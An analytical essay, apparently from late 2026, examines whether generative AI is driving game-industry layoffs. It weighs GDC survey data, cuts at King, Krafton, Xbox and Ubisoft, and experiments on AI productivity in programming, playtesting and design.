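The margin of error formula accounts for chance differences between random samples. If Harris had repeatedly drawn 615 people at random from the same pool, about 95% of its results would have fallen within the margin of the pool's true figure. The formula doesn't account for errors that arise if the pool differs from the industry, people ignore the invitation, respondents interpret a question differently, or their answers aren't true. A bigger sample would shrink the margin but wouldn't correct these errors.

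### What GDC's respondents said about AI

GDC published two editions of its survey in 2026 because it moved the report from the start of the year to the end. The January edition, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), covers more than 2,300 people. GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views* gives the survey dates as 4 November to 5 December 2025. GDC reports a margin of error of 3 points but acknowledges that the survey overrepresents North America and Western Europe. The United States accounts for 54% of respondents.

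The November edition of GDC's *State of the Game Industry* (2026) had over 2,600 respondents from 69 countries. *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that GDC wanted a more global sample, partly because developers in Asia have different views. Accounts of the results include 林's *遊戲開發者大會報告* (2026), from Taiwan, and IT之家's *GDC调查* (2026), from China.

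| Share of respondents | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at work | 36% | 40% |
| Critical of AI or its effect on the industry | 52% | 55% |
| Lost a job in a layoff in the past two years | 28% | 34% |
| Same, United States only | 33% | 39% |
| Laid-off respondents still without a new job | 48% | 54% |
| Current or latest employer had layoffs in the past year | 50% | 49% |

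*40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* (Lane, 2026) calls the change in AI use a slight uptick. If the November figure also has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference between the two figures is about 4 points, so chance could just about account for the whole rise. The wider mix of countries could also have contributed.

In January, GDC asked, "Do you use generative AI tools as part of your job?" At game studios, 30% said yes, compared with 58% at publishers, marketing firms and support companies. Among upper management, 47% said they did, compared with 29% of ordinary staff.

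Most of this use was fairly light. Of those who used AI, 81% used it for research or brainstorming, 47% for daily tasks such as writing emails, and 47% for help with code. Only 22% used it for testing or debugging and 19% for generating assets, or about 8% and 7% of all respondents. Few respondents, then, used AI for the kinds of work that Capcom and Square Enix are automating, though one engineer's testing agent can affect many testers who never use AI themselves.

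GDC's respondents have quickly turned against generative AI. The share who think it is bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in January 2026. GDC redesigned the survey during this period and warns against comparing years, but the change is too big for the redesign alone to explain. Artists are the most likely to think AI is bad for the industry (64%), followed by designers and writers (63%) and programmers (59%). Only 7% of all respondents think its effect is positive, compared with 19% of executives, who have more say over how many people a studio employs.

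But hostility to AI doesn't show how much work people have lost to it. When GDC asked people what guides their decisions about using AI, their biggest objections were the sources of its training data, its energy use and the risk to jobs. An artist who has lost no work may still hate AI because it was trained on other people's pictures.

### Are half of AI users hiding it?

Buser told Mobilegamer.biz that other surveys find 40 to 50%, and GDC's January report gives his theory some support. One game designer wrote, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." About 16% of respondents work at companies that ban generative AI, so anyone there who uses it has a good reason to keep quiet.

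But Buser's claim would require an extraordinary amount of concealment. If 90% of GDC's respondents really used AI, when only 36% said they did, then 54 of every 64 people who answered no were lying. They would have done so even though the survey let them answer anonymously and its organiser has no power over their jobs.

The respondents' written answers make it even harder to believe that 90% of them used AI. More than 1,600 people explained what guides their choices about AI, and about 30% of them opposed using it in any capacity. (GDC sorted the answers with an AI tool, so that share is approximate.) That is around 480 people, or a fifth of the whole sample. If 90% of the sample used AI, only about 230 people didn't, so at least 250 of these opponents would have to be using it anyway. Some opponents surely do, but one artist in Ukraine who called AI theft was open about using it, telling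 GDC, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. In the GDC survey, 36% of respondents said they use generative AI themselves, and 52% said people at their company or department use it. Buser's "40 to 50%" lies between the two figures. If Harris's respondents were thinking of their team's workflow, the fair comparison is between 90% and 52%, which reduces the gap from 54 points to 38.

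The samples also differ greatly. While 86% of Harris's respondents worked for companies with 500 or more employees, only about three in ten of GDC's worked for companies with 250 or more. If respondents answered for their workplace, company size matters a lot, because a company of 1,000 people is much more likely than a company of five to have somebody using AI. South Korea and Finland also have large mobile-game industries, and 林 reports that 70% of people at mobile-only studios use generative AI.

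Some differences between the surveys make the gap harder to explain. Harris surveyed people in game development, and GDC's figure for people at game studios is 30%, lower than for its whole sample. GDC also asked its question several months later, when AI use had probably grown.

GDC's report doesn't break down AI use by company size, so the remaining 38 points can't be divided up. Concealment may account for some of them. Pollsters can check for this with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I used generative AI at work this week". They ask only how many are true, so nobody has to admit to using AI. The difference between the two averages is the share who used it.

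Winning this argument would weaken Buser's case that AI is not taking jobs. If few developers use AI, and mostly for emails and brainstorming, as GDC's figures suggest, it is unlikely to have eliminated many jobs so far. But if nine in ten were already using it by mid-2025, it was in nearly every studio during a period of heavy layoffs, and he needs some other reason to think it didn't contribute.

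### The reasons employers gave for layoffs

In its January report, GDC asked people affected by layoffs to choose up to three reasons their company had given for cuts in the past 12 months. This was the closest the report came to asking directly about jobs lost to AI. The most common answer was restructuring (43%), followed by budget cuts and market conditions (38% each), a cancelled project (32%) and a change of strategy (31%). Six percent chose automation or AI, the same share as mergers and rising costs.

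That 6% is between 40 and 70 people, depending on whom GDC counted as affected, and some of them may have worked for the same company. Their answers still contradict Buser's sweeping remark, "That just doesn't happen", which he went on to soften. The result also supports his broader view that most of the layoffs have other causes, since very few people cited AI even though they could choose three reasons.

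Both conclusions depend on what employers chose to say. "Restructuring" doesn't explain why jobs were cut, so a publisher that laid off its translators because AI could do most of their work might truthfully call this restructuring, or a budget cut. A company whose game flopped might prefer to blame AI for layoffs, because that sounds better to investors. The 6% could therefore be too high or too low, though too low seems more likely given how many developers and players dislike AI.

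GDC also asked respondents what they blamed for the layoffs, and received more than 1,200 written answers, 700 of them from people directly affected. Many blamed mismanagement and greed. Others mentioned unrealistic expectations, tariffs or the adoption of AI tools, but GDC doesn't give the share for each. The answers are good evidence of what developers believe but weaker evidence of why the layoffs happened, because people who lose their jobs know what their managers told them but have rarely seen the budget.

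One programmer in India described a way for AI to lead to job losses without doing any of the work. The programmer wrote that investors want their money back from games quickly "so they can funnel it into the current fad (genAI)". A studio that closes for this reason has not replaced anyone with AI, so Buser could truthfully leave it out of his examples. But its staff would have kept their jobs longer if AI had been less attractive to investors.

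One respondent, a business director in Washington State, reported having already lost a job and knowing "countless others who have lost their jobs to AI". Another, a machine-learning employee in New Mexico, wrote that their company is intentionally building "a platform that will put all game devs out of work". This is close to the declared motive that Buser says he has never encountered in a game company, though it could be bravado, and it refers to all game developers rather than a team at the company itself.

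A better question would ask whether an employer or client now uses AI for tasks the respondent used to be paid for. A concept artist can often tell when a regular client stops ordering sketches and starts sending AI-generated ones to clean up. Freelancers would be especially worth asking, because companies don't announce layoffs when they stop hiring them. The Big Games Industry Employment Survey 2026 covers freelancing, but *Loyalty Wanes as Games Industry Becomes More Desperate* (Wagner, 2026), a preview of the survey, presents it alongside loyalty to employers and workers' own projects, not work lost to AI.

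### Out of work after a layoff

*GDC Survey* (Veligano, 2026) reports that 54% of the people in GDC's November survey who had lost a job in the previous two years were still unemployed. According to 林, 21% of all respondents had no job, up from 13% in the previous edition. The 21% includes people who were out of work for other reasons.

These figures probably overstate layoffs. According to Parzl (2026), in *Entlassungswelle*, GDC itself concedes that people who had been laid off were probably more likely to take part. If they were twice as likely to answer as others, a true layoff rate of about 20% would appear as 34%. Matthew Ball's count of reported layoffs fell by 40% in 2025, but in GDC's January survey, 17% of respondents had lost a job in the past 12 months, compared with 11% in the 12 months before that.

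The share of laid-off respondents still looking for work rose from 48% in January to 54% in November, partly because the November sample included more recent layoffs. Layoffs within the past year made up 68% of the total in November, compared with 61% in January. In January, 36% of those laid off one to two years earlier were still looking, which implies about 56% for those laid off within the past year. The larger share of recent layoffs would therefore raise the overall figure by only about 1.4 percentage points, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

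Layoffs are more common among American respondents than among others. In January the rate was 33% in the United States, which implies about 22% for the rest of the sample. *ゲーム業界でレイオフされた人、「過半数がいまだ失業中」との大規模調査* (Kano, 2026) suggests that finding new work is especially hard in Europe and North America. This would fit Ball's finding that new openings are increasingly in cheaper places. AI could also be part of the reason if studios now need fewer new people, but a jobless developer can't tell whether a post was moved to another country, given to an AI model or left unfilled.

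GDC's figures also probably leave out many laid-off games workers who have found jobs in other industries or given up looking. Leaving out those who found other jobs makes unemployment after layoffs look higher than it is, while leaving out those who gave up makes it look lower.

Layoff figures don't include people who never got a job in games. GDC surveyed about 50 students, and 74% were worried about their prospects. They mentioned the lack of entry-level jobs, competition from experienced people who had been laid off, and AI. The percentage is rough because the sample was small, but students would be the first affected if studios hired fewer people.

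Only about 3% of the more than 2,300 respondents to GDC's January survey worked in QA or player support, and about 1% lived in Japan. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about Japanese game testers, whose jobs matter most for judging Buser's examples of Capcom and Square Enix.

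## Job cuts at game companies and the part AI played

In GDC's January survey, 6% of people affected by layoffs said their employer had given automation or AI as a reason. They answered anonymously, so nobody can check what happened at their companies. When the company is named, outsiders can at least compare what managers said with what staff said and how the business was doing.

The strongest evidence against Buser's claim would be a manager's statement that AI now does the work of people the company dismissed. Accounts from the dismissed staff are weaker but still useful, because they know what their work involved and how well the software does it. A company cutting jobs and spending money on AI in the same year is much weaker evidence.

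### King's level designers and copywriters

King, the maker of *Candy Crush Saga* and a Google Cloud customer, is the best candidate for a counterexample. According to mobilegamer.biz, King was preparing in July 2025 to cut about 200 jobs, mostly those of middle managers and the people who write the text in its games and menus. About 50 people were due to leave *Farm Heroes Saga*, whose London team would shrink by half. King had also told many level designers and user researchers that their jobs were at risk.

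One employee said that "most of level design has been wiped", although the designers had spent months building tools to craft levels faster. "Now those AI tools are basically replacing the teams," the employee said, adding that the same was happening to the copywriters.

These people were well placed to judge what the tools could do, since their colleagues had built them, but less able to know why managers had chosen those jobs to cut. The site attributes the claim about AI to several sources, but the detailed quotations seem to come from one angry employee.

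Managers gave staff a different explanation. Someone who attended the meetings said King's leaders wanted to remove layers of management that slowed development, and to "merge and generalize" roles because they thought employees had become too specialised. This explains the cuts to middle management better than AI does, and AI is also an unlikely reason to remove the leaders of *Farm Heroes Saga*. But the two explanations could both apply to level designers, because a company can more easily give level design to generalists if a tool produces the first draft.

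Fortune (2025) had described King's use of AI more favourably two months earlier. *Candy Crush Saga* had more than 18,700 levels, and AI drafted updates to old ones, which designers would have found "extremely difficult" to do by hand. Much of that work would probably not have happened without AI, so it did not necessarily replace anyone's job. But software that can rework thousands of old levels may also be able to draft new ones, which King employed people to do.

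AI probably cost some of King's level designers and copywriters their jobs, but it is much less likely to explain most of the 200 cuts. Anyone who plays the game can check whether King kept releasing new levels at the old pace. If it did so with far fewer designers, that would lend some support to the employee's account.

King has since done better than most of Microsoft's game studios. *Fallout from Xbox layoffs continues as studios pivot* (Smith, 2026) reports that King avoided the September 2026 layoffs and took over Microsoft's casual games, such as *Solitaire*. This doesn't show whether King ever restored the level designers' jobs.

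### Krafton's hiring freeze

In October 2025, Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG*, announced a "complete reorganization" to become "AI-first" and said it would spend more than 130 billion won ($88 million) on AI agents and the computers to run them. According to PC Gamer's *Krafton launches voluntary resignation program weeks after declaring its 'AI-first company' future*, Krafton's chief financial officer, Bae Dong-geun, told investors on 4 November that the company had frozen all hiring except for AI staff and teams developing original games.

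About a week later Krafton offered to pay its employees in South Korea to leave. The payments ranged from six months' salary for those with a year or less at the company to 36 months' for those with more than eleven years. Krafton denied that it was trying to reduce its workforce and said it wanted to help employees decide for themselves whether to "continue the direction of change". Engadget's *Subnautica publisher transforms into 'AI first' company and introduces voluntary resignation policy* quotes a blunter statement, "Individual productivity must increase", under its headline.

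The denial is hard to take at face value, because a company that pays people to leave and doesn't hire replacements will have fewer employees. The terms also suggest that Krafton expected to manage without many of these people for a long time. If someone leaves with three years' salary, the company saves money only if the post stays empty for more than three years, ignoring benefits and office costs.

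But Krafton's case doesn't prove that AI had replaced anyone's work. The company had frozen hiring by early November 2025 but didn't plan to start spending the AI money until 2026, so it was acting on what it expected AI to do. The voluntary separation offer also doesn't look like a plan to remove particular jobs. Inven Global's *KRAFTON Launches Voluntary Separation Program Amid Major AI Transformation* reports that employees of any title or length of service could apply, so the company might have lost people whose work AI can't do.

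The exemption for original games could partly support Buser, who hopes that studios will use AI to make more of them. But he blames job losses on rising costs and falling profits, which fits Krafton badly because the company announced record profits on the same call as the freeze.

A hiring freeze also harms people who would otherwise have been hired, but they don't appear in layoff counts and can't be identified for interviews. Windows Central's *Xbox cut thousands of jobs, but a bigger threat to game development* uses Turkey as an example to argue that beginners losing their way into the industry may matter more than Xbox's layoffs. Krafton froze all but two kinds of hiring, so beginners, including the junior artists it would have hired in 2026, would have been among the first to lose out.

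### Microsoft's cuts in 2026

On 6 July 2026 Microsoft announced that it was cutting around 4,800 jobs, mainly in its commercial business and at Xbox, its games division. Asha Sharma, who had taken over Xbox in February, planned to lay off about 3,200 people, or a fifth of the division's staff. Half would go immediately and the rest over the following year.

Her reasons closely match the business problems Buser describes. *Xbox's CEO on 3,200 layoffs, four studios cut* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Xbox had invested more than $20 billion in games and hardware over five years, not counting Activision Blizzard, while its annual revenue fell by nearly half a billion dollars. In the latest quarter, hardware revenue was down 33%. "We simply spread ourselves too thin," Sharma said. She also said that components had become much more expensive and that profit margins were a third to a tenth of those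 at comparable businesses.

Amy Coleman, Microsoft's head of personnel, wrote in a message to employees, *The latest in our company transformation*, that the jobs "are not being replaced by AI", but that some everyday tasks "can now be automated".

What happened to the work at the studios leaving Xbox mostly supports Google Cloud's claim that AI is not taking game-development jobs. *Xbox's Reset Results In 1,600 Layoffs* (Parreno, 2026) reports that four studios were leaving for new management. Compulsion Games and Double Fine bought themselves out and kept their upcoming games. Ninja Theory was supposed to get a new owner, but two agreements "fell through", and by October it was laying off staff and facing closure, according to VGC's *Hellblade studio Ninja Theory has started laying off staff* (2026). Those layoffs stem from the failed sale, and there is no sign that software took over anyone's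 tasks.

Xbox cut another 268 jobs on 22 September, at Halo Studios and several other developers. Adam Isgreen, who lost his job as creative director of *Age of Empires* developer World's Edge, said the studio lost just under half its people. Some of the work at Halo Studios went to other people. Smith reports that Activision, which Microsoft bought in 2023, will make the next *Halo* game with a new team.

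Sharma said in July that Xbox hadn't cancelled any of its publicly announced games, although its workforce was shrinking by a fifth. This could be explained without AI saving labour, because the departing studios took some of the games with them, Xbox was removing layers of management, and it may have cancelled unannounced games. AI may still have made managers more confident that the remaining staff would cope.

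Coleman's denial also covered only "the roles eliminated today", not the 1,600 cuts planned for later or the 268 in September. On 26 October Microsoft offered to pay about 60,000 employees in four countries to leave. Millward's *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (2026) reports that Coleman's announcement didn't mention AI. Staff have until early December to decide. Xbox is one of the eligible divisions, but Output Lag's *Xbox staff are among 60,000 Microsoft employees offered a buyout* (2026) says Microsoft hasn't given a figure for it.

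### Jobs lost to AI's bills

Employers can cut staff to help pay for AI, even if the AI does none of those workers' tasks. Microsoft expects to spend $175 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in 2026. Output Lag calls the October offer the clearest sign yet of where that money is coming from. KeyBanc, an investment bank cited by Millward, says more cautiously that Microsoft is trying to protect its profit margins as AI infrastructure costs rise.

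KeyBanc's version is more plausible. Millward estimates that 18,000 people would leave if the offer were as popular as the retirement programme Microsoft ran in the spring. At the staff costs TechSpot gives for an expensive city, their departure would save $3.2 billion to $4.3 billion a year. This is about 2% of the $175 billion, so Microsoft can't be paying for its data centres mainly by shedding staff. But accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years, which makes the saving look much larger compared with the effect on one year's profit.

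The figure of 18,000 may also be too high. The spring programme was for employees whose age and years of service added up to 70, many of whom were presumably already thinking about retirement. It also included extended healthcare, which Output Lag says the new offer lacks.

If KeyBanc is right, AI is one reason that people at Xbox may lose their jobs, even though no AI system is making their games. Buser's remark that the pressure on studios is "outside of anything to do with AI" would then be wrong for one of the largest companies in the industry. But Xbox had enough other problems to make large cuts likely even if Microsoft had spent nothing on data centres.

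### Ubisoft and the problem with coincidences

In November 2026 Ubisoft, the French publisher of *Assassin's Creed*, announced 166 layoffs and a new generative AI studio at almost the same time (Shanklin, 2026, *Ubisoft lays off 166 more workers, opens a generative AI studio*). Kaneko (2026) reports in *Ubisoftが「ゲーム向けAI技術特化新スタジオ」の設立を発表* that the studio, called Motherbrain, is working on characters that remember what has happened to them, among other things.

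Ubisoft confirmed that its workforce had shrunk by 5,200 people over four years. In *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain*, Kerr (2026) jokes that readers can judge for themselves whether the job losses are connected to Motherbrain, the new studio.

Motherbrain, Ubisoft's AI subsidiary, didn't exist as a company while 5,200 people were leaving Ubisoft, so its products can't have replaced them. Ubisoft was already developing AI before it set up the subsidiary, however, so the departures may still be connected to AI. The 5,200 may include people who resigned or whose studios Ubisoft sold. Characters with memories are a new feature, like Square Enix's talking slime, and nobody was previously paid to provide them by hand.

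Job cuts could also lead companies to adopt AI. Kerr writes that Motherbrain is also meant to support Ubisoft's shrinking workforce. A company that has lost thousands of people has fewer left to work on each game, and more reason to buy tools that help them keep up. If the tools work, Ubisoft may never refill some of those jobs. AI would then be the reason those jobs were still unfilled in 2028, even though it hadn't caused the original departures.

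Layoffs and AI spending are now both so common that they will often coincide by chance. In GDC's January survey, half of respondents said their employer had laid people off in the past year, and 52% said colleagues at their company or department used generative AI. If the two were unrelated, about 26% of respondents would still work somewhere with both. To find out whether AI contributes to layoffs, a researcher would have to compare job cuts at companies that use it with those at similar companies that don't. Even that comparison could mislead, because a company short of money might both lay people off and turn to AI to save more.

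### Pandemic hiring, interest rates and failed games

Some good evidence supports the explanation that companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Ball estimates that spending on game content grew quickly until 2022 and much more slowly afterwards. A publisher that had hired as if the boom would last would soon have had too many employees. But this explains layoffs in 2023 better than layoffs in 2026, because by then companies had had several years to correct the mistake. Sharma does blame bets that Xbox made to grow, but she criticizes spreading money over too many projects, not specifically hiring during the pandemic.

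Higher interest rates are also a more convincing explanation for the early layoffs than for the later ones. The US central bank raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023. Investors who can earn 5% safely need the prospect of a much higher return to fund a game that may make money in six years. But the central bank began lowering rates in September 2024, and private funding for game makers still fell steeply in 2025, so something else must have been keeping investors away. They may have been put off by disappointing returns from games, or drawn to AI companies, which were competing for the same money.

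Smaller studios usually blame market conditions for layoffs. Auroch Digital, which makes the *Warhammer 40,000: Boltgun* shooters, said in October 2026 that it would lay off about a quarter of its staff because of "the same market conditions" that had hurt other developers, according to Gematsu's *Auroch Digital to lay off 25 percent of staff* (2026). It had released *Boltgun 2* twelve days earlier. The horror studio Supermassive Games laid off more than 70 people that month. GamingBolt's *Supermassive Games Lays Off “More Than 70” Employees* reports that the studio had described the planned cuts as necessary for sustainability.

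Outsiders learn very little about why a studio cut jobs when it cites "market conditions" or "sustainability." The studio could use either phrase if its game had flopped, a publisher had cancelled a contract, or it had found a cheaper way to make art.

Successful studios cut jobs too, so failed games can't explain every layoff. Sucker Punch sold 3.3 million copies of *Ghost of Yotei* in a month, yet a year later it reportedly cut 26 jobs, according to Output Lag. Shanklin writes that even developers at Rockstar fear layoffs while *GTA 6* brings in billions of dollars. A big team has less to do once its game is out, and the next game may spend years in pre-production. Studios laid people off at this stage long before generative AI existed.

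Mergers have probably led to job cuts as well. After buying Activision Blizzard, Microsoft owned many more studios, including several that could make a big shooter, so it could move *Halo* from one to another.

| 2026 | Company | Size of the cut | Reason given, or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Xbox | About 3,200, half of them immediately | Falling revenue, thin margins, component costs, too many projects |
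| 22 September | Xbox | 268 | Part of the restructuring that began in July |
| October | Supermassive Games | More than 70 | Sustainability |
| October | Auroch Digital | About 25% of staff | Market conditions |
| 26 October | Microsoft, including Xbox | Voluntary offer to about 60,000 | More choice for employees |
| November | Ubisoft | 166 | Announced alongside a new AI subsidiary |

### Why employers might exaggerate or hide AI's role

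Some companies have reason to exaggerate AI's role in their layoffs, which makes their own accounts less useful. Shareholders would rather hear that a company no longer needs workers than that it can no longer afford them. PC Gamer notes that companies have used AI to justify layoffs even though developers at Electronic Arts, another large publisher, reportedly find that it frustrates them more than it helps. Krafton was addressing investors when it described its hiring freeze, so it may have made its AI plans sound more advanced than they were.

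Studios also have good reasons to keep quiet about any job cuts due to AI. Many players object to AI-generated art, and *Over A Third Of Game Developers Have Lost A Job* (Haddick, 2026) reports that fear of AI is adding to developers' low morale. King's case suggests another reason. A studio that wants its level designers to build a level-making tool needs their cooperation for months, and they are unlikely to cooperate much if the studio announces that the tool will replace them.

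Microsoft has reasons both to credit AI for the Xbox job cuts and to deny that AI played a part. It sells AI to other businesses as a way to save labour, so it might like to say that AI let it run Xbox with fewer people. But it also has to deal with unions, angry players and tens of thousands of worried employees. Its denial deserves some weight because Microsoft gave up a sales pitch by making it, and more because it fits what Xbox did with its studios.

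Some of the best evidence may be in documents that companies have to write. In Britain, an employer that plans to make 20 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days must give employee representatives its reasons in writing. King's London cuts were large enough for this rule to apply. If a studio cited AI tools in its letter, that would be much harder to dismiss than an anonymous quotation. If it gave only other reasons, it would at least be committed to an explanation that staff could test.

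### Actors, artists, translators and outside testers

Buser's claim is about team sizes, so it doesn't cover people who work on games from outside the team. Voice actors generally work by the session, and studios often buy concept art, translation and testing from freelancers or outside companies.

The 3,200 job cuts don't include people employed by Xbox's outside vendors. Sharma thinks the division relies too heavily on these vendors, and it plans to spend less on them, according to Kanchwala in *'I Know This Is Painful'*. Ball's figures imply about 55 outside workers for every 100 employees across the industry. At that ratio, a company with Xbox's roughly 16,000 staff would use about 8,800 outside workers, and a 10% cut would affect 880 of them, more than three times the number laid off in September. This estimate is very rough because many Xbox employees don't make games. Sharma also says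 the aim is for employees to do more of the work, so vendors could lose contracts without AI replacing them.

AI can reduce a freelancer's income even when the client keeps hiring them. Suppose a translator earns $10,000 for translating a game's dialogue. For the next game, the publisher has AI produce a first draft and pays the translator $4,000 to correct it. The translator still has the client and a credit in the game, but the fee is 60% lower. If correcting the draft takes 40% of the time that translating did, the hourly rate is the same, but the translator needs two and a half times as many games to earn the same income. If it takes longer, the hourly rate falls too.

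In *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, the British union branch IWGB Game Workers and worker organisations from Ireland, Spain and Italy say that generative AI is already harming the industry's workers. This is a campaign statement, so it is better evidence of what unions want than of how many jobs have been lost. But the unions sensibly count concept art, reference pictures and machine-made first translations as uses of generative AI, even though players never see them. Capcom's promise to keep AI-generated assets out of its games doesn't cover this work, which is often a freelancer's whole job.

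Actors have won the best-known protection against AI. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike against major game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI, and its members ratified a new contract a year later. Companies that sign it must get an actor's informed consent before making a digital replica of their voice or likeness, and actors can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. These terms give actors a good deal of control over copies of their own voices, but they don't guarantee work for actors whose voices a company doesn't want to copy, because a synthetic voice is good enough for a minor character.

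In December 2023, the union for testers at ZeniMax, the Microsoft company that owns the publisher Bethesda, reached an agreement with Microsoft on AI. ZeniMax must tell the union when its use of AI may affect members' work, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks. The company can still automate testing, but it has to discuss it with the testers first. Employees of outside testing firms have no such right unless they have a union contract of their own.

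### Which of Buser's claims survive

These cases don't refute Buser's claim that companies don't adopt AI in order to get rid of a team. At King, the people who said AI was replacing them were inferring what managers intended, and the managers had talked about bureaucracy and specialisation. Krafton comes closer to refuting the claim, because within about a month its management announced the AI programme, the hiring freeze and the payments for employees who left. But it let employees choose whether to go and didn't single out a team. The two cases make Buser's statement that this "just doesn't happen" look reckless, but his milder statement that he hasn't met a company with this declared purpose could easily be true.

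An account by King employees seriously undermines Buser's claim that no team has shrunk after adopting AI. The employees named the tools, tasks and teams, and Buser names King as a major customer. Mobilegamer.biz published their account more than a year before he told Gizmodo that he couldn't think of "a single example". He may dispute it, but he would need King's staffing records to do so convincingly. Xbox and Ubisoft also have smaller teams, but the public evidence doesn't show that AI took over the work of the people who left.

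Buser's explanation best fits the layoffs as a whole. Xbox's losses, the failed sale of Ninja Theory and the troubles of small studios are all business problems, and together account for far more lost jobs than the cases with a credible link to AI. But he is wrong that the pressure has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft is cutting staff while it pays for data centres, and Krafton stopped most hiring in a record year because it expected to need fewer people.

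## What experiments and employment statistics show

King's managers and staff gave different reasons for the same job cuts, and outsiders can't tell who was right. Experiments avoid that kind of dispute by measuring only how much labour an AI tool saves. Researchers choose at random who may use the tool, or on which tasks, and compare how long the work takes. The results don't show what an employer does with the saving.

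### Programmers, timed with and without AI

The research organisation METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025, but no longer treats it as a guide to current tools (METR, 2026). It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers had expected it to make them faster. One of them wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

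METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI than without it, and the newcomers needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation.

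The effect of AI also varied a lot around the average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Technical workers' own estimates are far higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked them how much AI multiplied the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, presumably because they remembered how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. The true gain probably lies between the trial's estimate and the survey's, which is a very wide range.

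More studies don't narrow the uncertainty much. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, though a typical study uses only five. One researcher may count finished tasks while another asks programmers how satisfied they are, and averaging the two wouldn't make sense.

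### Agents that look for bugs

Testing is more relevant to Buser's examples than programming is. Maniar and Banatt (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, at Riot Games, the company behind *League of Legends*. They had ordinary AI models play Dogwood, a small unpublished role-playing game, so the models couldn't have learned the solutions from the internet.

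The models played mainly through commands such as "talk to this character", though they could also ask for a screenshot. The game reported whether each command had worked. One of the smaller models finished the main quest at a median cost of $0.69, in runs that skipped the fights and took 45 minutes or more. At the staff costs TechSpot gives for an expensive city, 45 minutes of an employee's time costs $70 to $94, though testers usually earn less than other developers. A second AI agent turned a successful run into a script that completes the game in under eight minutes without an AI model, so a studio could repeat the check on every new version for almost nothing.

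Maniar and Banatt measured how well the agents find faults by building 48 quests, each in a clean version and a version with a planted bug. The bugs included essential objects that were out of reach, wrong directions, and quest logs that gave away a twist. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 bugs. Astra filed 67 reports, and an AI judge with access to the game's code confirmed all but one. Astra also found 11 faults that nobody had planted.

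A studio can't conclude from this that it needs 65% fewer testing hours. People looking for the other 17 bugs wouldn't know which quests contained them, so they may have to test most of the game again. Agents would save more hours if they reliably missed the same kinds of bugs, because people could then concentrate on those. Maniar and Banatt also didn't give the quests to human testers, who might have found 45 of the bugs or only 25. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that agents are cheap and useful, but not how many testers they could replace.

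Results on AI game testing also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Jiang, Chen and Chen (*GBQA*) tested models on 30 games containing 124 bugs, and the best model found 48% of them. Riot's quests are a different test, so comparing the two scores doesn't measure progress, but the newest models in Riot's experiment didn't exist when Jiang and colleagues ran theirs. A studio that kept its testers in April because AI missed about half the bugs would have had good reason to check again by November.

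Some teams may already rely too much on agents. In *Rod Humble and Luke Dicken size up AI's real impact*, Feld (2026) reports a story that the game consultant Tadhg Kelly told on stage about a team that let agents do so much of the playtesting that nobody on the team had looked at the game.

### Design and artwork

There is less experimental evidence on artists and designers. The best recent trial is about app design, which in games is closest to designing menus and other parts of the interface. For *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 professional designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do but don't usually draw it. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which turns written requests into working designs. All the researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool.

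Everyone made the same three changes to a social media app, such as adding a comment panel that opens with a click. People who finished the tasks were about 20% faster with AI on average. The product managers saved roughly a third of their time, but the result for designers was weak. Across all three tasks, designers saved 17% of their time in one analysis, but in another they saved about 3 minutes, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They were clearly faster only on the comment panel, the hardest task, where they saved 26%.

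Stewart and colleagues timed only completed tasks, which probably understates AI's benefit to product managers. With AI, their chance of finishing the comment panel rose by 38 percentage points, so the timed group with AI included people who would otherwise have given up and were probably slow.

The trial suggests that designers can lose work to AI even if it doesn't make them faster. If a producer at a game studio can use AI to make a simple menu change without the interface designer, the studio needs fewer hours from that designer.

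Game artists' reports are less favorable to AI. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), a synthesis of qualitative research, found that generating images didn't help art teams get background artwork into their games any sooner. In classroom exercises with a tight brief, editing by hand was faster. Gains were most likely in early stages, when people make quick versions and throw them away, but preparing artwork for the game used up much of the time saved. These reports are at least fifteen months old, so they may understate what current tools can do with a finished asset.

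### From faster tasks to finished games

A large saving on one task can shrink a great deal before a product comes out. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, but it covers three generations of tools with the same method.

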